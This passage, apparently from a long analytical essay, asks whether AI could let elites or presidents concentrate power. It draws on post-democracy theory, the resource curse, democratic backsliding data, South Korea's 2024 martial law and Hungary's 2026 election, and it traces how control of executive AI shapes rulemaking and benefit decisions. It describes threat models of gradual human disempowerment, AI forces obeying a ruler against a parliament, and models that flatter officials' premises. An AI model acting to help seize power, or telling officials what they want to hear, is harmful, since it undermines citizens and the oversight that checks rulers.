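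Speed does not reliably distinguish the two either. The drift took decades in western Europe, but Crouch thought the former communist countries went from democracy to post-democracy very quickly after 1990, because their new parties had no roots in class or religion. Elite rule through AI could develop slowly. Qureshi described a scenario from a blog post by Anton Leicht in which people's belief in equal citizenship protects them at first, but a generation later the people in charge start to wonder why they should share anything with a population that contributes nothing. Hadshar agreed that this was a danger, though she doubted that rich countries care as much about the poor as the scenario assumes, given how little they spend on foreign aid.

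In both accounts, the elite has reasons to keep the institutions. Crouch points out that wealthy people are good at making these institutions work in their favour, since they own property that the law protects, can afford to go to court and can buy newspapers. The owners of AI companies would presumably also want courts to enforce their contracts.

The accounts differ most on whether citizens can reverse the result. When Carrigan suggested to Crouch in 2016 that politics had become incapable of producing movements that could strengthen democracy, Crouch replied that one should never say "incapable", because that rules out any possibility. Hadshar is less sure that people could recover from extreme concentration of power. Nazi Germany fell partly because rival powers conquered it, and the Soviet Union partly because rivals outcompeted it, but a single world power would have no rivals. Several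 powers might also use AI to enforce a permanent division of the world's resources among themselves, if the technology ever allows it. Both possibilities require much bigger assumptions than her American scenario. A country could have the filtered candidates and bought voters of that scenario and still have foreign rivals. Its citizens' chances of reversing the result would then depend on what power they still had at home.

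### If nobody takes power

Citizens might also lose their influence without anyone setting out to take it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) suspect that states serve their people more because they depend on their cooperation than because of elections. A state that needs skilled workers has a reason to build schools, and one that needs willing soldiers and taxpayers has a reason to give them rights. They think authoritarian governments in South Korea and Taiwan needed to invest in education and the rule of law, and that this helped to bring about democracy two generations later.

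AI could remove these needs one by one. The finance ministry would collect more tax from AI profits than from wages, and the police would rely on machines that don't refuse orders. Governments that held back would fall behind. The results might even be pleasant for a while, with less crime, less petty corruption and better public services. Parliament would still vote, but its members would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and what the existing law means. An oversight board would need more AI to check those systems.

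The historical part of this argument is plausible but more complicated than it looks. Kulveit and colleagues cite work by the political scientist Agustina Paglayan, who found that states often expanded primary schooling after civil wars to teach obedience. Those rulers depended on their people in the sense that they feared them. But fear of revolt and need for labour are different kinds of dependence, and AI might remove one well before the other.

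This process might leave no elite in control either. Kulveit and colleagues expect politicians as well as voters to lose control of important decisions. Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, similarly argues that the strictest authoritarian governments will find autonomous AI as hard to control as democracies do. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional, with many agents contributing to it. A society that had lost control in this way would not be post-democratic in Crouch's sense, because post-democracy requires an elite that makes the decisions. But it might pass through a post-democratic stage first, while company heads and ministers still controlled the AI systems and citizens no longer did.

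In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), the Czech philosopher Petr Jedlička objects that this story leaves out politics and includes only feedback that makes things worse. He expects two hostile blocs to form, people who live off the AI industry and people who have lost their jobs to it. He also expects the shock to differ between countries, and to be softer in the European Union because of its tradition of protecting workers. Many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than workers displaced by earlier machinery. American screenwriters have already gone on strike for rules on AI.

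Jedlička is right that people will probably fight. Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance, but they expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion against it. Jedlička's own examples show why timing matters, since people would have less to bargain with once no employer or government needed them. The Luddites, English textile workers who smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, had little lasting effect even though Britain still needed millions of workers. The screenwriters had more success because the studios needed scripts.

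### Is AI revenue like oil revenue?

No country has yet replaced its workers with AI, but some governments already live on money that their citizens do little to produce. In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine use these governments as a guide to what AI might do. They argue that states look after people because people bring in money and can threaten a government's hold on power by voting or rebelling. Oil weakens the first reason. Countries that live on oil or minerals instead of taxes, known as rentier states, often do worse by their citizens, which economists call the resource curse. AI that replaces workers would give governments a similar income that would never run out. To tell whether this is happening, Drago and Laine suggest watching corporate taxes, which made up 11.5 per cent of the average rich country's government revenue in 2022. If that share rises towards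 the oil share in Norway or Saudi Arabia, they think the curse is taking hold.

Norway is the difficult case because it has a lot of oil and an excellent democracy. Hadshar offers two explanations. Norway may have been safe because its institutions were strong before it found oil, which would be good news for other democracies. Or it may have been safe because it depends on oil less than the Gulf states do, which would be bad news, since she expects almost all government revenue to come from AI eventually.

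Recent accounts give some idea of the size of the difference. The Norwegian government's *Revised national budget 2026* puts its net petroleum income at about 664 billion kroner in 2025. Total public revenue that year was probably about 2,100 billion, based on official figures for the second half of the year in Trading Economics' *Norway Government Revenues*. The Saudi Ministry of Finance's *Quarterly Budget Performance Report* gives oil revenue of 607 billion riyals out of a total of 1,112 billion. Oman's finance ministry reported 8.5 billion rials out of 12.1 billion, according to the business news site Zawya.

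| Country | Share of revenue that Hadshar or Drago and Laine give | Share from 2025 figures |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | 30% | About 32% |
| Saudi Arabia | 75% | 55% |
| Oman | About 70%, as for the Gulf in general | 70% |
| Equatorial Guinea | About 90% | Unconfirmed |

Equatorial Guinea's figure is hard to check. According to the IMF's *Third Review Under the Staff Monitored Program*, the government was still preparing a report to make its oil and gas sector more transparent. Its oil income is also probably shrinking. The IMF (2026) says its programme there helps the country adjust to "structurally lower hydrocarbon output", and FRED's *General Government Revenue for Equatorial Guinea* (2026) shows total revenue falling from 26.5 per cent of the economy in 2022 to 17.9 per cent in 2024. If depending on oil income allows a government to ignore its people, Equatorial Guinea's government should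 soon find that harder.

The Saudi figure weakens Hadshar's second explanation. Oil's share of Saudi revenue fell from 60 per cent in 2024 to 55 per cent in 2025, mainly because oil income fell by a fifth. That is still well above Norway's share, but the difference is modest for one meant to explain why Norway is a democracy and Saudi Arabia an absolute monarchy. Saudi Arabia also raised about a quarter of its 2025 revenue from taxes on goods and services, and the people who paid them did not get a vote in return.

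Norway also lives on unearned money more than its reputation suggests. The state puts its petroleum income into a fund and draws on the fund for its budget, as Norsk Petroleum's *The government's revenues* explains. Arctic Today reports that the government plans to spend 579 billion kroner from the fund in 2026, more than a quarter of a year's public spending. The fund invests abroad, so this money depends very little on Norwegian workers, yet Norwegians can still vote their government out.

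Drago and Laine accept that institutions matter. They cite research by Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those that were already fairly democratic did not. Other researchers doubt that a political resource curse exists. In a 2011 study, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods, some from as early as 1800, instead of comparing rich oil states with poor farming ones. They found no general tendency for growing resource income to make a country less democratic. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Michael Ross replied in 2014 that oil began to obstruct democracy from about 1980, after governments had taken control of oil profits from foreign companies.

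That reply matters for AI because it suggests that the outcome depends on who keeps the money. Norway can tax oil profits at 78 per cent partly because an oilfield can't move to another country. An AI company can move more easily, and a government that can't tax it will still need its citizens' taxes, or will run short of money. In that case the company gains power without ending the state's dependence on its citizens, which is closer to Crouch's account of global firms than to an oil state.

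Oil money doesn't always lead governments to neglect their people's welfare either. Drago and Laine argue that rentier states have no incentive to build better schools, but Saudi Arabia spent 35 per cent of its 2025 budget on education, health and social development, about twice what it spent on the military. They also quote Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which had similar resource income per person and had each kept the same ruler since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, child deaths in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births to 9. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog explain the difference by arguing that rulers provide for their people when they fear a revolt.

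The oil evidence therefore supports Hadshar's scenario better than Drago and Laine's bleaker prediction that most people will end up poor. A government with plenty of money may well pay for comfortable lives without giving people any say, as several Gulf monarchies do. But Drago and Laine give a good reason not to be reassured by Oman: a ruler who gave in to the threat of revolt can change his mind when the threat goes away, and AI surveillance and autonomous weapons might remove it.

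We can't use oil states to test that part of the argument, because none has ever been able to do without human workers. Saudi Arabia spent 41 per cent of its 2025 budget on paying government employees, and its rulers still rely on them to teach, process permits and guard the palace.

### What citizens could still refuse to do

Work is the most important thing that most people can withhold. Hadshar calls it a valuable good that nobody can seize, because a government can lock people up but can't take their ability to work and use it without them. Under post-democracy, people can still withhold their work, even if they rarely do. A general strike would stop the trains and empty the tax offices even in an entirely post-democratic country, but it wouldn't stop anything in Hadshar's scenario.

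The best objection to the AI accounts is Qureshi's point that pensioners and unemployed people don't produce much but are still represented. Drago and Laine's argument allows for this, because they list voting separately from economic value as a reason for governments to care about people. If voters can still vote a government out, it has to please them even when it doesn't need their taxes.

Hadshar replied that most people in the world don't live in democracies, that AI could change people's beliefs quickly and in strange ways, and that she would not want to rely on the goodwill of whoever ended up in charge. The example of pensioners is also less reassuring than it looks, because pensioners live among workers who have parents and expect to grow old themselves. So governments have never had to deal with an electorate made up entirely of people they don't need.

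But losing their economic value would not be enough to make voters powerless. Something would also have to keep elections from offering them a real choice, as biased AI systems do in Hadshar's scenario and campaign professionals do in Crouch's theory. The AI accounts explain how people could lose the power to strike or refuse, but something like Crouch's theory is needed to explain why people with a vote would fail to use it.

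The difference also affects what citizens can do. In Crouch's post-democracy, they have fallen out of the habit of acting together, and they could recover at any time by organising. In Hadshar's scenario, they would have to organise before their work is no longer needed. She said in December 2025 that she would not be very worried about extreme concentration of power if AI stopped improving, because employers and governments would still need people. AI has improved a good deal since then, but in late 2026 people are still needed. Citizens who want to set limits on a government's AI can therefore still back their demands with a strike, but post-democracy makes it less likely that they will do so while it still works.

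## Can elections, parliaments and courts survive elite control and still remove rulers?

Hadshar expects elections to continue in a country where a few oligarchs decide almost everything important. It is less clear whether voters could still use them to remove anyone. Institutions can last for centuries without that power. The Roman consulship outlived the republic by more than five hundred years, and no emperor ever lost his throne in a consular election. It therefore helps to ask first why rulers keep such institutions, and then how often people have used them to remove rulers.

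### Why rulers keep elections and parliaments

Augustus turned the Roman republic into a monarchy but kept its offices, though he could have abolished them after winning the civil wars. His great-uncle, Julius Caesar, had shown the risk of ruling too openly. A group of senators stabbed Caesar to death in 44 BC, within weeks of his becoming dictator for life. In 27 BC Augustus announced that he was handing the state back to the Senate and people. Romans went on electing consuls, and the Senate went on meeting. Augustus later wrote that he had held no more official power than his colleagues in each office, but he controlled the provinces where most of the legions served.

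The old offices made Augustus's rule look lawful and gave ambitious nobles something to compete for besides his own position. He also needed those nobles, because senators commanded his legions and governed provinces. His successor Tiberius moved the elections from the people to the Senate in AD 14, and the historian Tacitus reports that the people only grumbled. The Senate helped bring down Nero in AD 68 by declaring him a public enemy, but his guards had already deserted him.

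The modern equivalent is electoral authoritarianism, in which rulers hold multi-party elections on terms that make them very hard to defeat. The political scientists Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way studied 35 regimes of roughly this kind in *Competitive Authoritarianism* (2010). Opposition parties competed seriously in all of them, but the government had most of the money and television time and could use prosecutors against its critics. Fewer than half had become democracies by 2008. In several of the others, the incumbent lost power but his successor governed in much the same way.

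Such rulers want to look legitimate, an approach that has become more common than ruling by terror. In *Spin Dictators* (2022), Sergei Guriev and Daniel Treisman classified non-democratic rulers who lasted at least five years by how many people they killed or jailed for political reasons and whether they tolerated some opposition parties and critical media. The share who kept violence low and relied mainly on manipulating information rose from about one in eight of those who took power in the 1970s to just over half of those who took power in the 2000s. The change may not be permanent, since Vladimir Putin started in this group and later turned to open repression.

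Peru in the 1990s shows how much a ruler can weaken democratic institutions without closing them. Vladimiro Montesinos, President Alberto Fujimori's intelligence chief, bribed judges, politicians and the owners of television channels, and kept records of the bribes. John McMillan and Pablo Zoido analyzed those records in 2004 and found that the typical bribe to a channel owner was about a hundred times the bribe to a politician, so Montesinos evidently feared the news more than Congress. In September 2000, a small cable channel that Montesinos hadn't bought showed a leaked tape of him paying a congressman, and Fujimori was out of office about two months later.

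A ruler can also learn from elections what frightened people won't tell him. The economist Ronald Wintrobe's "dictator's dilemma" is that the more people fear a ruler, the less he knows about what they think of him. Even an unfair vote shows him roughly where people are discontented. Beatriz Magaloni's study of Mexico, where one party governed from 1929 to 2000, describes how the party used election results to decide which places to reward and which to punish. Huge victories also showed ambitious politicians that leaving the party was pointless.

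Jennifer Gandhi and Adam Przeworski argued in 2007 that a dictator who needs the cooperation of rival groups can similarly use a legislature to bargain with them in a controlled setting, by giving them seats and some influence over policy. They found that dictators who offered enough of these concessions tended to last longer.

### Which of these reasons would AI weaken?

No ruler has yet been able to replace his informants and administrators with AI, so one can only reason from rulers' motives for keeping these institutions. The need for information probably weakens most. An AI system could read far more complaints, private messages and spending records than any secret police, and people may tell a chatbot things that they wouldn't tell a pollster. But people who know that the government is reading will hide what they think, and a secret ballot is one of the few places where they can safely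 show it. Still, an election also reveals to everybody else how unpopular the ruler is, which he could avoid by measuring opinion privately.

Better information could also prevent what Treisman calls "democratization by mistake", in which dictators lose power through their own blunders. Augusto Pinochet called a plebiscite on his own rule in Chile in 1988, apparently expecting to win, and lost. He then asked his fellow commanders for emergency powers, and they refused. A ruler with good forecasts would not have called the vote. If he had lost one anyway, an obedient AI army would have let him take those powers without the commanders' agreement.

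AI makes it less necessary for rulers to manage some rivals, but not others. Augustus could have ignored the senators if something else had run his provinces. But if half a dozen people control the AI systems and the data centres, they still have to settle disputes with one another, and they may want a parliament to bargain in and courts to enforce what they agree. These institutions would then survive mainly to serve the elite.

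How much a ruler needs legitimacy is harder to judge. Legitimacy makes obedience easier to secure, which matters less once his staff and soldiers obey anyway. But it matters a great deal before then, while he still depends on the people who install the systems. Foreign governments and investors may also care about it afterward.

AI would also weaken the reasons for *closing* a parliament. Rulers abolish elections because they are afraid of losing them. A ruler who can forecast the result, influence it and survive a bad one risks little by holding an election, while abolishing it might start an avoidable conflict. I suspect most institutions would survive for that reason, though it is little comfort that elections would continue because they no longer threatened the ruler.

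### How often has backsliding been reversed?

Elections and courts have often been more dangerous to rulers than the rulers expected. The best evidence comes from the V-Dem Institute in Gothenburg, whose country experts score how democratic each country is. Scholars dispute such scores, but no other source covers so many countries for so long. In *When Autocratization is Reversed*, Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues (2024) used these scores to look for democratic turnarounds, or "U-turns", in which a country becomes much less democratic and then recovers.

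They used an index that runs from 0 to 1 and covers fair elections, the right to vote, free speech and free association. A decline begins with a fall of at least 0.01 in a year and counts if the total loss reaches 0.10. A recovery has to be just as large, and it belongs to the same episode if it starts within five years of the end of the decline. The researchers concede that five years is arbitrary, though it gives most countries time for one election. The cut-off can look odd in practice. Argentina's military government of 1966 to 1973 counts as part of a U-turn, but the one of 1976 to 1983, which lasted about as long, doesn't, because six years passed between the end of the decline and the start of the recovery.

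Between 1900 and 2022 they found 204 completed democratic declines, of which 98 (48 per cent) were reversed. Since the mid-1990s the share has been about 70 per cent (32 of 46). In 93 per cent of the 98 reversals, the country returned to roughly its earlier score or exceeded it. Nord later counted 102 reversals out of 198 declines.

The recent figure somewhat overstates how often democracies recover, because it leaves out 40 declines that were still under way in 2022. If none of those countries recovered, the recent rate would be under 40 per cent. Institutions also tend to work late. Nord and Lindberg (2025) counted 99 declines that began in democracies. Democracy broke down in roughly 80 per cent of them, and 46 per cent of the 99 ended in a U-turn, meaning that democracy recovered. They report that strong courts make breakdown less likely, but that legislatures can do very little once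 a decline is under way. Many of the recoveries came after opposition parties united around an election with support from protesters, judges and foreign governments.

Matías Bianchi, Nic Cheeseman and Jennifer Cyr think that V-Dem's label is too optimistic. In *The Myth of Democratic Resilience* (2025), they point out that in 36 of the 68 cases where a country returned to about its earlier score, the country was not a democracy at the start or the end. The method also puts the Netherlands after the German occupation in the same class as South Korea under elected presidents. They found that among countries that went from democracy to authoritarian rule and back after 1994, only Mali and Malawi then held their level of democracy for five years, and both had stopped being democracies by the sixth.

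In *Alarm or Caution?*, Somer and McCoy (2026) apply an even stricter standard for recovery. Of 25 countries that have backslid since 1990, they count four that regained their original quality of democracy, and only Sri Lanka has kept it for more than five years. Even that case is doubtful, since Bianchi and colleagues use Sri Lanka to show how hard it is to rebuild institutions full of the old ruler's appointees.

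These criticisms weaken the claim that democracies recover well more than they weaken the narrower claim that voters can remove rulers. In Zambia, President Edgar Lungu restricted the press and public meetings but still lost the 2021 election and left office. His successor, Hakainde Hichilema, may well have become intolerant of critics since then, as Bianchi and colleagues argue.

These figures are harder to apply to a government run by AI, because every ruler in them needed other people. A comparative study by the GIGA institute in Hamburg found that recovery seemed to depend more on how long a decline had lasted than on how deep it was at first. If that is right, AI could do harm just by helping a ruler stay in power for a few more years, even if he became no harsher.

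### South Korea, December 2024

South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on television at about 10:30 p.m. on 3 December 2024. The opposition controlled the National Assembly and had been cutting his budget and impeaching his officials. His decree banned the Assembly's activities, but the constitution lets the Assembly end martial law by majority vote. To do that, enough members had to meet before soldiers cleared the building.

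Police closed the gates. Some legislators climbed the walls and others never got in. Special forces arrived by helicopter, and some broke windows to enter the main building. The Constitutional Court later found that Yoon had telephoned the police chief six times and had ordered troops to break down the doors and drag people out before there was a quorum (Korea Pro, *Full text*, 2025). At 1:02 a.m. the 190 members inside voted unanimously to end martial law, and the cabinet lifted it before dawn.

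The troops could probably have stopped that vote. Their commander, Kwak Jong-keun, said three days later that he had refused the order to remove the legislators because it was clearly illegal, according to Bloomberg's *Special Forces Chief in Seoul Defied Order to Drag Out Lawmakers* (2024). He claimed less credit when he spoke to parliament the following week. In Asia Business Daily's *Phone Call Revealed at National Defense Committee*, he says he asked his field commanders whether to fire warning shots or cut off the electricity, and agreed when they said no. Other officers had already slowed the operation. I-CONnect's *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders* describes a 40-minute delay to the helicopters and military lawyers' objections to seizing the election commission's servers.

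These accounts should be read with care, because after a failed coup everyone has a reason to say he resisted it. The police chief testified that he had decided not to carry out an order to arrest legislators (Financial News, 2025), but his officers still blocked the Assembly. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun became a public hero for telling reinforcements not to cross a bridge to the Assembly. In August 2026 prosecutors charged him with taking part in the insurrection and said his actions were not a refusal, according to Asia Business Daily's *Colonel Cho Seonghyun Referred to Trial*. They suspect him of passing on the order to deploy, and Herald Business' *Cho Seong-hyeon faces insurrection charges for relaying order to deploy troops* describes evidence that he told the waiting units to leave their guns in the vehicles and take batons.

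The safest wording is probably the Constitutional Court's, which credited the vote to public resistance and to the "passive execution of duties by the military and police". Most of the men involved drove slowly, asked for clarification and waited to see what would happen, without either mutinying or doing what Yoon wanted.

Parliament and the courts then removed Yoon by ordinary procedure. The first impeachment vote failed because his party boycotted it. The second passed on 14 December with 204 of 300 votes, according to Diritti Comparati's *Failed Self-Coup Attempt in South Korea*. The Constitutional Court unanimously dismissed him in April 2025. In July 2026 the Supreme Court upheld a seven-year prison sentence for him, while he was also appealing a life sentence for rebellion, according to ABC News' *S. Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (2026).

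Suppose robots built to obey the president and the defence minister had landed on the Assembly's lawn. No field commander would have refused orders, and no driver would have gone slowly. An AI system could also have approved the flights at once and found the 14 politicians and others whom Yoon's officials were trying to locate. I don't see how the Assembly would have reached its quorum. Yoon might still have failed over the following weeks, when banks, ministries and crowds in Seoul refused to cooperate, but he would have started from a much stronger position.

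Robots built to put the constitution first might have done better than the soldiers, who knew the rule against stopping legislators from entering their own parliament but still broke the windows. The law was clear that night. The Assembly had an explicit right to vote, and the rule about letting legislators in is about as simple as such rules get. In most constitutional crises, the law itself is in dispute.

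### Hungary, April 2026

Viktor Orbán lost Hungary's parliamentary election on 12 April 2026, after governing for 16 years and rewriting the constitution and electoral law. Four days earlier, Somer and McCoy had listed Hungary among nine countries where democracy was still eroding. With 98.9 per cent of the votes counted, the opposition party Tisza had 53 per cent, and Orbán's Fidesz and its ally had 38 per cent (Gizińska, *Elections in Hungary*, 2026). Turnout was a record 79.5 per cent, according to preliminary figures (PISM, *TISZA wins constitutional majority in Hungarian parliamentary elections*, 2026).

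The electoral system favours whichever party comes first, which this time was the challenger, Tisza. It won 138 of 199 seats with 53 per cent of the vote, enough seats to change the constitution. Orbán conceded that night, calling the result "painful for us, but clear", as quoted in RFE/RL's *Hungarian Opposition Leader Magyar Scores Landslide Win To Oust Orban*.

Péter Magyar, Tisza's leader, became prime minister in May and used his majority much as Orbán had used his, though for a different purpose. OSW's *Magyar's first 100 days in office* (2026) describes a rapid effort to dismantle the institutional foundations of Orbán's system and restore the rule of law. Heitzer's *Ungarn* (2026), a review of the same period in an Austrian news magazine, says that Magyar drove Orbán's loyalists from office, including the head of state, and ordered the public broadcasters to pause and reflect. Carothers,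 in *How Is Hungary's New Government Doing?* (2026), sees a government rebuilding democracy energetically, with occasional stumbles. Many Hungarians support the changes, but analysts consulted for Hanson's *Can Peter Magyar Undo Orbanism Without Repeating It?* (2026) warn of a backlash.

Poland shows why Magyar is in a hurry. Donald Tusk's government came to power there in 2023 without such a majority, and a president and constitutional court friendly to the previous government obstructed its reforms. Magyar has avoided that problem because almost nobody can stop him, but this also means his voters have to hope that he gives up some of his power.

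Hungary had no equivalent of the soldiers in the corridor. Millions of people voted against Orbán, thousands counted the ballots, and Orbán accepted the count. If he had decided to stay, police and officials would have had to enforce that decision. Nobody outside his circle can know whether he considered asking them, or what they would have answered. A police force that was certain to obey would have given him the option of staying. He might still have conceded, since Hungary depends on its membership of the European Union and ignoring the election would have put that at risk.

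AI would have had more opportunity to change the result in the two years before the vote. Magyar came from Orbán's circle and had been married to a justice minister. He became famous in 2024 when he broke with the government and published a recording of her discussing interference in a corruption case. If AI systems do a ministry's confidential work, fewer people have inside information to disclose. A government with unlimited automated inspectors could also have examined every Tisza donor and local organiser. The election might then have been held on the same day and counted honestly, but with no opponent capable of winning.

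AI could make a handover easier or impossible, depending on whose instructions the systems follow. If they obey whoever lawfully holds the office, a new minister could direct them from the first day, and officials' old loyalties would matter very little. That would have helped Tusk. If they obey Orbán or his party, Magyar would have won office with nobody to carry out his instructions. Even the better arrangement has a drawback. Przeworski's argument for elections is that losers leave quietly because they expect another chance to win, and a leader who is about to hand his enemies a perfectly obedient state has more reason to doubt that he will get one.

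### Would strong institutions carry over?

Many political scientists would think this too gloomy. Levitsky and Way (2023) argue in *Democracy's Surprising Resilience* that most countries that became democracies between 1975 and 2000 have stayed democratic even though conditions abroad turned against them. They credit economic development, urbanisation and the difficulty of consolidating authoritarian rule. Chong and Gradstein's *Democratic Backsliding and Recovery*, which covers 202 countries from 1900 to 2024, finds that autocracy's apparent advantage in durability largely disappears after adjusting for the historical mix of countries. According to Nord and Lindberg, 54 per cent of democracies have had no backsliding since 1994. Kaufman (2025) agrees that outright collapse is less common than people fear, but adds that such counts miss many declines that stop short of it.

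On this view, existing courts, laws and habits will shape how governments use AI. Judges can rule on a contract for police robots, and legislators can demand to know whom the robots obey. People also remain at the top of every chain of command, and they can go to prison, as Yoon has. A general who would hesitate to send soldiers into parliament because he expects a trial may hesitate to send machines for the same reason.

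I find the first half of that more convincing than the second. Fear of prison worked in Seoul partly because so many people felt it. Kwak worried about what would happen to his soldiers afterwards, and his field commanders presumably worried too. An automated force would leave only the president and one or two others with anything to fear, and a president who has declared martial law has already taken that risk. Wealth and cities also protect democracy less than they seem to. They have helped largely because they gave many people money, skills and organisations that the government didn't control, and AI could make those skills much less valuable.

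Courts and legislatures could still do a great deal if they act before the government buys these systems. A democracy with independent judges could forbid its government to buy any system that would obstruct a vote in parliament or ignore a court order. This would be harder in a country like Orbán's Hungary, where the leader had already chosen many of the judges. Acting early matters even in a country like South Korea, where the National Assembly voted down martial law in December 2024 about two and a half hours after the president declared it. If the troops had been robots, that would not have been enough time to find out whom they were built to obey.

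## How does control of an AI system become control of government decisions?

Most people encounter the state through routine decisions, such as a tax assessment, a refused permit or a stopped payment, rather than through military force. Executive AI, meaning AI systems that advise, draft, decide or act for the executive branch of a government, can enter this routine work at many points. Whoever controls the system at one of those points gains some control over the result.

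### One benefits rule, from idea to appeal

Before an American agency changes a rule, such as who qualifies for a disability benefit, somebody has to decide that the rule needs changing. According to *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (Ascher, 2026), the US Treasury has reported a tool that identifies regulations for repeal. Such a tool can set the agenda even if officials make every decision. If it ranks a thousand rules and officials have time to read only the top fifty, the person who chose the ranking criteria has ruled out the other 950.

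Officials then compare options. Ascher, a lawyer at the policy group Governing for Impact, thinks language models can help here, for example by summarising research and generating arguments against a proposal. But their answers also tend to match what users want to hear, and a premise that a user introduces early in a conversation can be taken for granted in later answers. An official who asks how to cut the cost of the benefit may get five ways to cut it and no mention that claimants are sicker than they were ten years ago.

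Drafting a rule takes months, so agencies are strongly tempted to automate it. ProPublica reports that the US Transportation Department has planned to let employees produce a proposed rule in minutes with Google's Gemini, and that an official there told colleagues, "We want good enough." The effect of a benefits rule depends heavily on details that the agency head may never read, such as the definition of "able to work" or the number of days a claimant has to send in medical records. If AI writes these passages and a tired official skims them, nobody may have consciously chosen the definition or the deadline.

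The agency must publish the draft and answer significant public comments. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses AI to judge whether each commenter supports a proposed rule, opposes it or is neutral, according to *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (Lee, 2026). Counting comments this way can hide an important one, perhaps from a nurse who has noticed that the rule would exclude people on dialysis. Ascher doubts that an agency can check a summary of thousands of comments without reading them again. A contributor to Notice & Comment, an American blog on administrative law, adds that the law treats a written reply as a sign that somebody thought about the criticism, and AI makes such replies easy to produce. Critics of the procedure respond that human officials are often "dug in" by this stage and don't listen either. If so, AI does less harm here than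 earlier, when officials are still making up their minds.

Once the rule is in force, staff apply it to claimants. In Goldsmith and Rozenshtein's conversation *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein estimates that rulings on individual cases make up about 99 per cent of what the executive branch does, by volume if not by importance. If an AI system helps decide these cases, whoever controls it can change the outcomes without changing the rule. Suppose a model scores claims from 0 to 100 and the agency pays everyone above 60. Someone who raises the threshold to 70 changes who gets the benefit, with no public comment. Rozenshtein thinks that a model for scoring asylum applications would be easy to build, and that one president could tune it to refuse everybody and another to do the opposite.

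The agency also looks for fraud, and people can be more or less involved. Danaher's *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016) borrows three terms for this from the debate about military drones. With a human "in the loop", software picks out a suspect only when an official asks it to. With a human "on the loop", it searches all the time, and officials can override it. With the human "out of the loop", the software itself stops the payment. An IT manager at the US Department of Agriculture has said that budget cuts make keeping a human in the loop "untenable" (Will, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*, 2026). Ascher would instead limit an agency's use of AI to what its staff can properly review.

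A claimant who loses the benefit can appeal, but this helps only if the hearing officer can reach a different answer. An officer who consults the same model under the same instructions may give the claimant the same decision again. Courts have a related difficulty. They can strike down a rule that rests on factors Congress did not intend the agency to consider. But as Goodwin and Salem argue in Notice & Comment's *FAR from the APA*, an agency that can't see what its model weighed may have relied on such a factor without knowing it.

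Politicians are often the last to hear about a problem with an AI system. Tech Policy Press' *Where is accountability when governments deploy AI* describes how designers set a system's priorities early, while residents complain to elected officials only after seeing the results.

### Who holds the controls

The agency in this example may own very little of the system it relies on.

| Control over | Who usually has it | What it can change |
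|---|---|---|
| Training | The developer | Which answers the model tends to give, perhaps without the buyer's knowledge |
| Standing instructions | The agency, a contractor or the president's staff | Which goals and rules apply to every answer |
| Data | The agency, other agencies and private data firms | What the system has on each claimant |
| Computing power | A cloud company or a government data centre, with money from the legislature | How much work the system can do |
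| The off switch | Whoever runs the servers | Whether the agency can process claims tomorrow |

Developers know things about their models that their government customers don't. In 2025 the US housing department received a tool called SweetREX, which reviewed more than a thousand sections of its regulations. An economics undergraduate had created it, but it ran mainly on Google's Gemini, so the government probably didn't fully know how Google had trained that model. Goodwin and Salem trace this ignorance to purchasing law. Agencies buy most of their AI under rules for commercial goods, which limit the government to the terms other customers get, and those customers can't demand training data or audit logs. In March 2026 the government's central purchasing agency proposed a clause that would bind contractors directly, and the technology industry objected that it threatened intellectual property.

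A developer that hosts its own model can also refuse certain uses, a power at issue in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. A developer can't do this with a model that anyone may download. Rozenshtein points out that Meta could not have stopped the government from using its Llama model to monitor federal employees. Downloadable models free an elected government from depending on a company, but they also take away the company's power to refuse, which few other outsiders have.

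A president needs no technical skill to control these systems. He can order every agency to adopt the same standing instructions and dismiss agency heads who refuse. The Supreme Court extended that power in June 2026, when it upheld Donald Trump's dismissal of a member of the Federal Trade Commission. In a separate, narrow ruling, it found that he had not let a Federal Reserve official argue her case before firing her (Bomboy, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, 2026).

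An agency keeps some control if its staff can reject what the system produces. At the housing department, officials treated SweetREX's recommendations as correct unless employees justified their disagreement in writing. This rule made disagreeing more work than agreeing, which moved power away from the staff even though the software hadn't changed.

### Five ways to strengthen a president

In his October lecture *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, Rozenshtein (2025) describes five ways AI could concentrate power in the White House. Four would expand what a president can do, and the fifth would tighten the president's control over how the government carries it out. Rozenshtein thinks all five are possible with AI that existed then or would exist within a few years.

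American presidents have broad emergency powers, and courts usually defer to them. These powers used to be tolerable because emergencies ended. Rozenshtein expects AI-assisted attacks on power grids and banks to make the threat permanent. A crisis might pass in 48 hours, but the surveillance a president ordered on the first day would stay in place for the next crisis.

Perfect enforcement, his second mechanism, would change the effect of laws without anyone amending them. Legislators have set harsh penalties assuming that prosecutors would pursue serious cases and ignore small ones. If AI found every visa overstay and started proceedings against each person, the same statutes would become much more severe. Enforcing the whole law against everybody could hurt more people than the more obvious abuse of enforcing it only against opponents, and a president could say that he was only doing what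 Congress had told him to do.

Rozenshtein also fears that a president could flood public debate with AI-written messages, since the First Amendment does not limit how much the government itself says. In his example, after a scandal breaks, a parent in Ohio sees fake crime statistics, while her neighbour, a law student, sees posts about a partisan witch-hunt. This is the weakest of the five, because the president's opponents could use similar tools and the scheme also depends on social media companies burying news of congressional hearings.

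National security agencies keep their AI secret, and even its designers can't fully explain it. Rozenshtein imagines a military system that detects an intruder in the electrical grid at 3:47 a.m. and disables foreign air defences within about three minutes, which the president learns only at breakfast. The example doesn't fit well with his thesis, because the executive branch has become more powerful but the president has decided nothing.

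### The president's opinion on everything

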